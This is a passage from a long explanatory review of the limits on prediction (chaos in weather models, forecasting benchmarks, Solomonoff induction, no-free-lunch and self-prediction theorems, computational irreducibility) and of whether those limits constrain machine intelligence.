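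The estimated limit on weather forecasting came from early computer models of the atmosphere. Small errors didn't grow at all in one model, doubled every ten days in another, and doubled every five days in a third. The five-day figure became generally accepted, and Charney's committee concluded that the limit was about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

Lorenz later illustrated the reasoning with forecast errors that double every four days. An error of 1°C grows to 4°C after eight days, which most people would tolerate, and to 32°C after twenty, which makes the forecast worthless. Estimates of the doubling time have since fallen. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) measured 33 to 37 hours in recent AI weather models.

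In 1969 Lorenz described a model in which smaller errors grow faster. A mistake about a small eddy soon spreads to a cloud, then to a thunderstorm, and eventually to the large weather systems that forecasters care about. Better instruments could extend forecasts without limit if errors of every size doubled at the same rate, but in this model each improvement adds less time than the one before. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in precision adds five days, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on. However many improvements followed, they would add less than ten days in total. This limit is much stricter than the one in the horizon formula because it holds for any initial error above zero, however small.

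Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this view. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. They ran a forecast from each of 732 starting times in 2020, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have made it more accurate. They repeated this many times. The final changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, yet they reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average.

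Vonich and Hakim extended the procedure to 32 days for 61 of the starting times. These forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, and still had some detectable skill after 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather it is supposed to predict. Four days ahead, the improved starting conditions cut GraphCast's error by 62%, but that of another model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. Much of the adjustment may therefore have compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the estimate of the atmosphere's starting state.

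In their November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, and got similar improvements. They then adjusted both, accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. The method is a promising way to separate errors in the starting conditions from errors in the model, though it still relies on knowing the outcome.

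In physics-based simulations, tiny disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, find that AI weather models lack this rapid growth, which is another reason for caution. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same for four recent models.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the training data, which omit small and fast processes. Pangu-Weather comes in several versions that move forward in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps kept its skill for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps kept it for only 2.0 days, and its errors grew more like those of a physics simulation. They argue that the long-step models learn how small processes affect large ones on average, without the rapid growth of errors that comes with simulating the small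 processes.

Such a model can make excellent forecasts and still be a poor way to measure the atmosphere's own limit. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small errors may have only a weak influence on large weather systems, because their forecasts followed the real weather for a month. But they chose each starting state by looking at the month it had to match, so their result can't show that a more accurate measurement of the true starting state would have done as well. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, a 2024 review, also holds that longer forecasts aren't impossible. The two-week limit remains an estimate that nobody has proved or refuted.

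Forecasters can improve a great deal without reaching the two-week horizon. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). Up to 6 September that season, the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately, by as much as 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. An extra day is small compared with two weeks, but it matters to a city deciding whether to evacuate.

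### Forecasting elections and wars

Nobody has a reliable equation for politics, and people, unlike clouds, can react to a forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think most of the error remaining in trained people's forecasts is irreducible, meaning that no forecaster could remove it with the information available. They also expected AI to have no meaningful advantage over trained people at persuasion.

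Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score can also illustrate irreducible error. Suppose the best possible analysis of all public information gives an event a 90% chance, and such events do happen nine times in ten. A perfect analyst would then average a score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, and greater intelligence could not lower it without new information.

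ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, tests AI models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the models can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others ask how figures such as economic statistics or counts of armed conflicts will change. For comparison, the institute recruited members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty because people and models didn't all answer the same questions.

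In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in the comparison. Those are roughly the scores a forecaster would get by always giving the eventual outcome a probability of 72% and 68%, respectively. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line would bring them level with the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 is now far behind the best systems, so its score doesn't show whether the gap still exists.

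In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with mostly human entrants.

A tie between AI and superforecasters would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and only a clear win for AI would count against it. The scores after the two draw level would be more informative. If several generations of stronger models stalled near 0.08 on comparable questions, that would be good evidence of a floor. Scores that kept falling would mean the best human forecasters had left information unused.

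### The Fragile Families Challenge

Sociologists had already run a large test of how well anyone can predict the course of a single life. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 2020) used a study that had followed 4,242 families with children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams up to 12,942 pieces of information about each family, covering the child's birth to age nine. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, for half of the families, and had to predict them for the other half.

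The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average. A simple formula with four variables, including the mother's education, did almost as well as the most complex machine learning.

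The teams used many different methods, and their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, so cleverer analysis of the same data would probably have added little. That doesn't show that lives are unpredictable, because the data had obvious gaps. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables. The surveys also stopped at age nine, so they couldn't record a parent losing a job when the child was 12, or a teacher taking an interest at 13.

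To demonstrate a real limit, a researcher would have to find many families with identical records and different outcomes. With almost 13,000 variables, no two families match. Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish irreducible error from learning error, which comes from having too few examples or using the wrong method. A low score reflects an unknown mixture of the two.

Weather forecasting shows that inferring a limit on prediction from the failure of some methods can be badly wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an old estimate that forecasting from past records would take $10^{30}$ years of data. The estimate assumed that the forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today. Neural networks learn general patterns instead and forecast well with about 40 years of data.

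### Whether complex systems rule out human-level AI

A much stronger conclusion comes from Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Jobst Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur and Barry Smith a philosopher, and their 2023 book sets out to show that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They argue as follows:

1. Human-level AI requires technology at least as intelligent as a person.
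2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So human-level AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith compare a machine with general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and say engineers will never build a machine that matches even a crow. They think mathematicians would need a discovery more far-reaching than calculus to get around the fourth premise.

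Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they claim a mathematical impossibility without proving it mathematically. Their evidence for the fourth premise is that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any known type of model, which doesn't rule out types not yet discovered. He adds that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model, and that the experts they cite for this idea say complex systems are algorithmic. The comparison with perpetual motion is also weak, because no theorem rules out new mathematics the way a well-tested law of physics rules out perpetual motion.

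Rapaport also rejects the second premise. Most AI researchers want a machine that can do what a mind does, by whatever method, so they don't need to copy how a brain works. There is also no generic brain to copy. People's abilities vary, and a machine would only have to fall within the human range. It would not need exact predictions either, since people drive, talk and plan without them. A self-driving car that sometimes crashed would still be worth having if its accidents were fewer and less serious than those of human drivers.

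Chaos also makes the third premise look doubtful, because a machine could match a particular brain's abilities without being able to predict that brain. Suppose brains are chaotic, and someone could copy a person perfectly except for one misplaced atom. The two would soon have different thoughts, and neither could reliably predict the other, but they would be equally intelligent. Similarly, a weather simulation keeps producing realistic storms long after it has stopped matching the actual weather.

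Experience since 2023 also counts against the argument. Landgrebe and Smith regard mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and devote a chapter to arguing that machines will never achieve it. AI systems now hold long conversations and write proofs of famous theorems, and their developers built them without a predictive model of any brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that this isn't mastery in their sense, but they would then have to name some use of language that machines will never manage and show why.

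### Waiting for experiments

Some missing information doesn't exist yet, because nobody has done the experiment that would produce it. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists detected it only in 2012, after building a big enough collider. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) tries to calculate how much intelligence can speed up discovery when each test takes a fixed time.

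Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models a scientist who must choose which hypothesis to test next. A fraction r of the candidates would lead to progress. With probability β, the scientist picks the best of these, and otherwise picks a candidate at random. The chance that a test is productive is therefore

$$\pi = \beta + (1 - \beta)r$$

Luuk treats β as the measure of intelligence. If all tests take equally long, a scientist with a higher β makes progress faster by the factor

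$$M = \frac{\beta_{high} + (1 - \beta_{high})r}{\beta_{low} + (1 - \beta_{low})r}$$

In his main comparison, an ordinary agent has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one has a β of 0.9.

| Share of candidates that are productive, r | Speed-up from superintelligence, M |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 8.3 |
| close to 0% | almost 9 |

The speed-up can't exceed $\beta_{high}/\beta_{low}$, which is 9 here, however hard the problem is. In Luuk's simulations it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. The length of the tests also limits how short the total time can be. An agent that always chose the best candidate needed 9.4 units of time when a test took one unit, and 902 when a test took 100.

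The algebra is correct, but the ceiling of 9 comes from the chosen values of β, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with one that chose almost at random, the ceiling was 1,000 and the simulated speed-up reached 82.

Luuk's agents also test one hypothesis at a time, whereas a clever experimenter looks for tests that rule out many at once. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 hypotheses is true and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average. If each test could eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses, ten weeks would be enough. This gain comes from designing better experiments, which Luuk doesn't count as intelligence in his model. He acknowledges that he also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results. Many laboratories can work in parallel, though he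 points out that this helps less when each discovery depends on the one before.

Still, even with the best design, reliably finding one hypothesis among 1,000 takes at least ten yes-or-no tests. The tests can also be slow. In drug development, Luuk writes, making a compound takes days or weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. If the trials alone take eight years out of twelve, a machine that did everything else instantly would finish only 1.5 times as fast.

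Luuk accepts that purely digital work mostly avoids this bottleneck, because a computer can run a program or check a proof in seconds. In medicine, an AI could shorten the wait by finding an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that shows whether a treatment is working. But someone would first have to follow some patients for years to establish that the sign predicts how they fare.

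## Limits that logic sets on every predictor

Logic would prevent even a forecaster with perfect measurements and unlimited memory and computing time from predicting everything. Such a forecaster could wait for any experiment, and it would have no measurement errors for chaos to amplify.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published the most powerful general method of prediction that anyone has described, and AIXI uses it. Given data as a string of 0s and 1s, the method assigns a probability to the next bit.

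1. Find every program whose output begins with the data so far.
2. Give each of these programs the weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits.
3. Add up the weights of the programs whose next bit is 1, and divide by the total weight. The result is the probability that the next bit is 1.

Suppose the data are 01010101 and only three programs fit. The first is 10 bits long and alternates between 0 and 1 forever, so its next bit is 0. The others are 15 and 16 bits long, and both switch to a run of 1s after the eighth bit. The three weights are in the ratio 64 : 2 : 1, so the probability of a 0 is 64/67, or about 96%. If the next bit is 0, the two longer programs no longer fit.

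*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit on the method's total error when some program generates the data:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr) \leq K \ln 2$$

Here $M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the method gave to the actual bit at step $t$, and $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the whole sequence. If the shortest program for the sequence is 1,000 bits long, the errors add up to at most 693, however long the sequence continues. Over the first million bits, the average error is below 0.07%. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a version that must guess 0 or 1 at each step makes at most about 1.4 mistakes per bit of the program, or about 1,400 here.

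For random sources, such as a biased coin, a similar bound limits the squared differences between the method's probabilities and the true ones. The method learns how biased the coin is, but it can't predict individual tosses.

These bounds don't show when the errors will happen. For example, if the data consist of one picture with a million bits of detail, repeated forever, nearly all the errors come during the first showing.

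No computer can carry out the method exactly, because the third step requires determining which programs will produce another bit. A program that has matched the data so far and is still running might output its next bit in a minute or never, and deciding which is a form of the halting problem. A computer can approximate the method more closely by running more programs for longer, but it cannot calculate how close it is. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) reports Solomonoff's proof that any other method with the same error bound must also be uncomputable.

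This rules out perfect general prediction by a computer, but approximations can still be good. Leonid Levin's computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a 100-bit program that takes a million steps counts as about 120 bits. Ordinary file compressors also approximate Kolmogorov complexity, since they are built to find short descriptions of data.

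### A contrarian sequence for every predictor

For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every bit. The program runs the predictor on the sequence so far, appends the opposite of the predicted bit, and repeats this with the longer sequence.

Suppose a predictor always guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the contrarian sequence begins with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 and the next bit is 1. The sequence is therefore 101010…, and the predictor gets every bit wrong even though the pattern is easy to continue.

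In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proves that for every computable predictor there is a sequence whose every bit is the opposite of what it predicts, and that the program generating this sequence need be only slightly longer than the predictor. The same argument works against predictors that give probabilities, because each bit of the sequence can be the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor's error is then at least about one half at every step, so its total error grows without limit, and no computable method can have Solomonoff's bound. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's own method because no program can compute its predictions.

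Every computable sequence has a predictor that gets it right, because a predictor can contain the program that generates the sequence. A predictor "learns" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and a very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns a sequence that starts with a million random bits and then continues with 0s forever.

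But a simple predictor can't learn all complex sequences. Suppose a predictor is 500 bits long, and adding 50 bits of instructions makes a program that outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor is always wrong about that program's output, so it can't learn every sequence that has a 550-bit program. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of at least about $n$.

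Legg also shows that predictors of roughly this size exist. One stores the exact count of programs up to $n$ bits long that produce output forever. It runs all programs up to that length until that many have produced enough output, and ignores the rest. But no general method can calculate this count, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to build such a predictor.

Proving that a predictor has this power is even harder. Suppose a formal system proves only true statements, and let $n$ be a million.

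1. Write a program called Searcher, which goes through every proof in the system until it finds one that some predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to $n$. It then outputs that predictor.
2. Searcher can be short. It needs the rules of the system and the number $n$, which takes only 20 bits to write down. Suppose it is 1,000 bits long in total.
3. If Searcher ever found a predictor, it would itself be a 1,000-bit description of that predictor.
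4. But any such predictor has a complexity of about a million. Searcher therefore never finds one, so the system contains no such proof.

Infinitely many of these predictors exist, but the system can't prove that any particular one works. Legg puts the threshold at around $n = 1{,}000$ for reasonable choices of system and programming language. He concludes that, past some point, very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment. That doesn't have to slow engineers down much, since they already judge neural networks by testing them.

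Another of Legg's results makes the theorems less of an obstacle to machine intelligence. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the $n$th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large enough $n$. This limit doubles with every bit, so it soon exceeds the number of steps that any physical computer could take. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore ones that nobody could generate for long.

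This short predictor is useless in practice, because after 50 bits it needs about $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps to predict the next one. For real machines, the predictor's computing power relative to that of the data source matters more. To contradict a predictor, the source has to run it first, which an opponent with a copy and slightly more time can do but a storm or a protein cannot.

### No free lunch

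The no-free-lunch theorem, which Towell used to argue that no single kind of intelligence is best for every purpose, concerns learning from examples. In the 1990s David Wolpert, now at the Santa Fe Institute, published its best-known versions. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple one. Let $X$ be a finite set of cases and $Y$ a finite set of labels. Choose the true labels at random, so that every possible labelling of $X$ is equally likely, and show a learner the labels of some cases but not all. On average, every learning algorithm then mislabels exactly this fraction of the unseen cases:

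$$\frac{|Y| - 1}{|Y|}$$

With two labels the average error is one half, and with ten labels it is 90%. Blind guessing does equally well.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose you have tasted six kinds and all were bad. The other two could be labelled good or bad in four ways, and the table shows how many mistakes three learners would make.

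| True labels of the untasted kinds | Learner predicts bad, bad | Learner predicts good, good | Learner predicts bad, good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad, good | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good, bad | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Good, good | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first learner expects the pattern to continue and the second expects the opposite, but they do equally well on average.

The usual reply is that the actual world isn't a uniform draw from all possible worlds. If every labelling is equally likely, the six bad bowls provide no evidence about the other two, so the theorem starts from an assumption that makes learning impossible. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. Under a uniform distribution over possible colours, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

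Real data differs measurably from random data. Any given compression program can shorten fewer than one in $10^{30}$ of all possible files of a given length by more than 100 bits. Yet *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) finds that real datasets are highly compressible and that neural networks favour simple patterns. Even networks designed for images have biases that suit very different data, such as tables.

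Wolpert never denied that some algorithms work better in practice. He argued that anyone who uses one must justify the belief that the world suits it, and that a uniform distribution is the average case among all possible distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this doesn't avoid making an assumption, because averaging over distributions also requires a choice of weights. They think Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution and hasn't done so.

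A weaker statement holds without it. Every learning rule that uses only data does badly in some situation where another rule does well. So every learner needs a bias towards some patterns, and people have such biases too.

Lattimore and Hutter propose a very general bias toward the simplest labelling that fits the examples. This bias needs varied examples. Suppose the cases are the 16 strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight will probably settle on "always 0" and get the other eight wrong, but one that sees a random selection would probably find the rule. Lattimore and Hutter also show that some algorithm beats chance on average when simpler problems are more likely, although they call this result "extremely weak".

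The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that would succeed in every imaginable world, including worlds where experience doesn't help with prediction. It doesn't set a low ceiling on learning in a world with patterns.

### Predicting from inside the world

A forecaster is also part of the world it forecasts. Suppose a friend announces whether you will order tea or coffee, and you always order the other. Your friend can't announce a correct forecast, even knowing exactly how you will respond to each one. Your friend could still write down a correct forecast and seal it in an envelope, so the obstacle is the announcement rather than a lack of knowledge.

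Some announced forecasts can allow for their own effects. Suppose 9,000 drivers would normally cross a bridge, but one driver stays away for every two cars in the official forecast. If the forecast is 8,000, only 5,000 cross. If it is 6,000, 3,000 drivers stay away and 6,000 cross, so the forecast is right. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that an election also has a self-consistent forecast, as long as the vote responds to the published forecast without sudden jumps. His result does not cover the tea drinker, whose response jumps between tea and coffee with nothing in between.

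Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine can't fully predict its own future, even if it obeys strictly deterministic laws. It would need a complete description of its present state, but recording that description changes the state. The machine must then describe the change, so its information about itself is always slightly out of date. Popper inferred that even classical physics is indeterministic in a sense. That inference is too strong, because earlier events could fix a later one even if nothing inside the world can calculate it in time. The argument also allows a lot of partial self-prediction. For example, a laptop can estimate fairly accurately when its battery will run out.

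In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) made this kind of argument exact. He starts with the set $U$ of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device consists of two functions on $U$. For each history $u$, $X(u)$ is the device's setup, including the question it gets, and $Y(u)$ is its yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" The definition covers observation, memory and control as well as prediction.

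His first theorem is that every device fails to infer something. The proof is to ask the device whether its answer to this very question will be "no", since both "yes" and "no" would be wrong.

The question can seem to be about the outside world. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe will answer a question at 11 o'clock. The laws of physics determine the set of states that the universe could be in at noon if the answer is "yes". The computer is asked beforehand whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. If it answers "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers "no", the universe will be outside, so both answers are wrong. The theorem holds without chaos or quantum randomness, and even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. Telling the computer the right answer in advance doesn't help either.

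The second theorem is that two devices can't both infer each other's answers if people can set them up independently of each other. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives the example of Bob and Alice. We ask Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and we ask Alice whether Bob is not thinking "yes". Their answers match if Bob is right and differ if Alice is right, so at least one of them is wrong.

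Wolpert accepts that such limits are often "not relevant", because people usually want to know about particular quantities, and for any one quantity the mathematics allows a device that infers it. The second theorem could matter more for rival machines, since neither could rely on predicting everything the other does. But the theorem limits what the machines can predict about each other, so both could still be far better than people at predicting everything else.

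### Processes without a shortcut

In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram proposed that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their state after many steps much faster than by going through the steps.

His main examples are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, with a fixed rule for producing each new row from the last. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. This rule has a shortcut that lets you skip the rows in between. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 in the starting row.

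Under Rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour was 1 and both the cell and its right neighbour were 0, or if its left neighbour was 0 and at least one of the other two was 1. When the pattern starts from a single 1, its middle column looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 to anyone who could determine whether finding the $n$th cell in that column always takes at least on the order of $n$ steps. He presented the question as open, so irreducibility was then a conjecture even for his best-known example.

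The time hierarchy theorem implies that some computations, including Timed Contrary, have no large shortcut. Matthew Cook proved that another of these systems, Rule 110, can imitate any Turing machine, so no program can answer every question about what it will eventually do. But this doesn't show that all its patterns take a long time to predict. Wolfram's broader principle is that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated computations. If true, it would make irreducibility common, but nobody has proved it, and it would have to be stated more exactly before anyone could.

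Even real irreducibility would mainly limit detailed forecasts. A computer can sometimes run through the steps faster than nature does, as in weather simulations. Forecasters may also need only the large-scale behaviour. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some irreducible systems of cells follow simple, predictable rules when you group the cells into blocks and ignore the details inside each block.

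### Whether an agent can know its own horizon

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly combines incompleteness with chaos to argue that no agent with a consistent reasoning system can compute its own maximal prediction limit for arbitrary chaotic environments. This limit is the longest time for which the agent's forecasts stay accurate to within some tolerance, whatever the starting state. The agent has a reasoning system, a predictor and an internal model that only partly describes both.

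The word "arbitrary" matters because an agent that knows how precise its measurements are and how fast errors grow can calculate its horizon with the usual formula for chaotic systems, which Ganguly's paper also uses.

The paper only sketches a proof of the general claim. It links the problem to the halting problem but never constructs an environment whose horizon would reveal whether a given program stops. It also assumes that errors keep growing until they exceed the tolerance, so a search for the first failure would always end, whereas a search for the moment a program stops might not. The appeal to Gödel has a similar gap, because a system that can't prove its own consistency may still be able to prove how accurate a particular predictor is.

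It is easy to prove the weaker claim that no agent can work out its forecasting horizon in every environment. An environment could follow a simple pattern while a program runs in the background, and become chaotic if the program stops. The agent's forecasts would stay good forever only if the program never stopped, and no agent can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

That result would rule out a universal method for an agent to calculate its own limits, but it wouldn't lower those limits. An agent can still estimate its horizon from experience, as weather services do when they compare old forecasts with what happened.

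Ganguly suggests that growing errors of this sort may explain why language models go wrong in long chains of reasoning, but offers this as an illustration and reports no experiments. The comparison is weak because a reasoner can check its work and catch small errors before they build up, as AI systems do when they write proofs in Lean.

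## Whether the limits bind data handling but not intelligence

Someone could accept every theorem discussed so far and still deny that any of them limits intelligence, on the grounds that the theorems restrict how a machine processes data and intelligence is something else. No well-known author seems to have stated this view in full, but different people have stated parts of it, often for different purposes.

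### Where the claim comes from

The oldest part of this argument comes from a 1947 lecture by Turing, quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and added that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine might show if it made no pretence at infallibility. So he thought the theorems ruled out a machine that always answers and is never wrong, but he didn't say that intelligence has no limit.

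One of the Asilomar principles, "capability caution", warns against strong assumptions about upper limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to 15 interviews with researchers. In six of them, researchers discuss this principle, but none says that the limits of computation apply to data handling and not to intelligence.

Their reasons are mostly about uncertainty. As Conn reports, Stefano Ermon of Stanford pointed out that people a century ago could hardly have imagined today's technology. Bart Selman of Cornell, in Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), thought it wrong to assume either that machines will become superhuman or that some limit will stop them, because exciting progress in AI had stalled before. Francesca Rossi of IBM saw no upper limit for AI that helps people to think. Her colleague Banavar didn't want to limit AI artificially,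 but he defined intelligence partly as the ability to process information, which conflicts with the claim.

In Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017), Yampolskiy said that people who work on AI safety should assume that AI will become as capable as possible, because researchers in complexity and cryptography usually assume the worst case. This is advice about planning, so even someone who is sure that intelligence has a ceiling could follow it, as long as they don't know where the ceiling is.

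Other writers separate computing from intelligence to argue that machines are not intelligent. In a conversation published by Mind Matters (2020), the computer engineer Robert Marks says that computers have become faster but not more intelligent, because they can only run algorithms. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) lists machines that diagnose diseases and win grandmaster chess matches, and denies that any of them is even slightly intelligent. If intelligence is something other than processing data, a machine that only processes data might have none. Anyone who uses this distinction to argue that machine intelligence is unlimited therefore has to explain how machines become intelligent in the first place.

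### Whether intelligence is the choice of what to process

One version of the claim is that intelligence lies in choosing what to compute. A well-known puzzle shows the appeal of this view. A player removes two opposite corners from a chessboard and tries to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. The player could spend days trying arrangements, but someone who thinks of counting the colours can prove the task impossible without trying any. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each.

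The argument could go like this:

1. The theorems concern fixed problems. They tell us whether any program can solve a problem in every case, and how many steps this takes.
2. An agent usually has a goal, and it can reach the goal by answering any of several questions.
3. Intelligence consists in choosing which question to answer, and how exact the answer needs to be.
4. A good choice avoids the questions that would take too long.
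5. So the theorems limit an agent's processing but not its intelligence.

The main objection is that choosing what to process is itself a computation, so the same theorems apply to it. Suppose an agent has to decide which programs to run, and a program is worth running only if it will eventually stop. An agent that always chose correctly would have solved the halting problem.

Complexity limits also apply to choosing. Suppose a doctor can order any of 100 blood tests and wants the smallest set that can tell any two of 50 diseases apart. There are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 of the tests. In general, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, no fast program always finds it. A separate part of the machine could make the choice, but that part would also run a program, and something would have to choose what that program processes.

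The conclusion in step 5 is therefore false. But the argument draws attention to how a program is chosen, which complexity theory mostly leaves out. In 1973 Levin described a method that avoids this choice for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs every possible program side by side, halves a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length, and checks whatever the programs output. If a program of $\ell$ bits would find the solution in $t$ steps, Levin's method takes roughly $2^{\ell} \times t$ steps.

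The factor $2^{\ell}$ stays the same however large the problem gets, so by complexity theorists' usual standard Levin's method is about as fast as the best program. But if that program is 100 bits long, the factor is about $10^{30}$. An agent that picks the right program at once avoids all this extra work, and the usual notation for running times doesn't show the saving. The theorems apply to choosing, but most aren't designed to measure how much a good choice helps.

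### Whether shared limits can separate people from machines

In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson writes that whether P equals NP matters greatly for AI but "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". If P and NP differ, the difference limits all ordinary digital computing, and he thinks it might plausibly limit brains too. He adds that a proof that P equals NP would not guarantee a robot uprising, though it might hasten one.

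Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Brains and computers are both physical systems, and a Turing machine could compute whatever either of them computes.
2. So if no program can solve a problem in every case, no person can either.
3. Brains also have no known physical trick that would make them exponentially faster than computers on hard problems.
4. So if P and NP differ, people have no fast and reliable method for NP-complete problems, just as machines don't.
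5. A limit that applies to both in the same way doesn't tell us how far apart they are.
6. So these limits can't show that machines will stay near human level.

This argument already treats all thinking as computation, so pointing out that choosing is also a computation doesn't refute it. People who agree with Lucas or Penrose would reject the first step. For everyone else, the fifth step is the doubtful one, because two agents with the same limit are equal if both have reached it, as a careful adult and a computer have in tic-tac-toe. Applying the argument to a particular task therefore also requires evidence that people are still well short of the limit.

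The argument also doesn't show that intelligence is unlimited. The speed of light limits both a snail and a spacecraft, so we can't use it to work out how much faster the spacecraft is, but the spacecraft still has a top speed. Heninger and Johnson use such shared limits to look for ceilings, because whatever limits a superintelligence with unlimited computing also limits anything less intelligent.

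Two systems can be subject to the same limits and still differ enormously in ability. People and AI systems could compute the same functions given unlimited time and paper, but Gwern warns against concluding from this, as some do, that people could understand anything an AI could. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might also understand human civilisation in this sense. No such ant will ever exist, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

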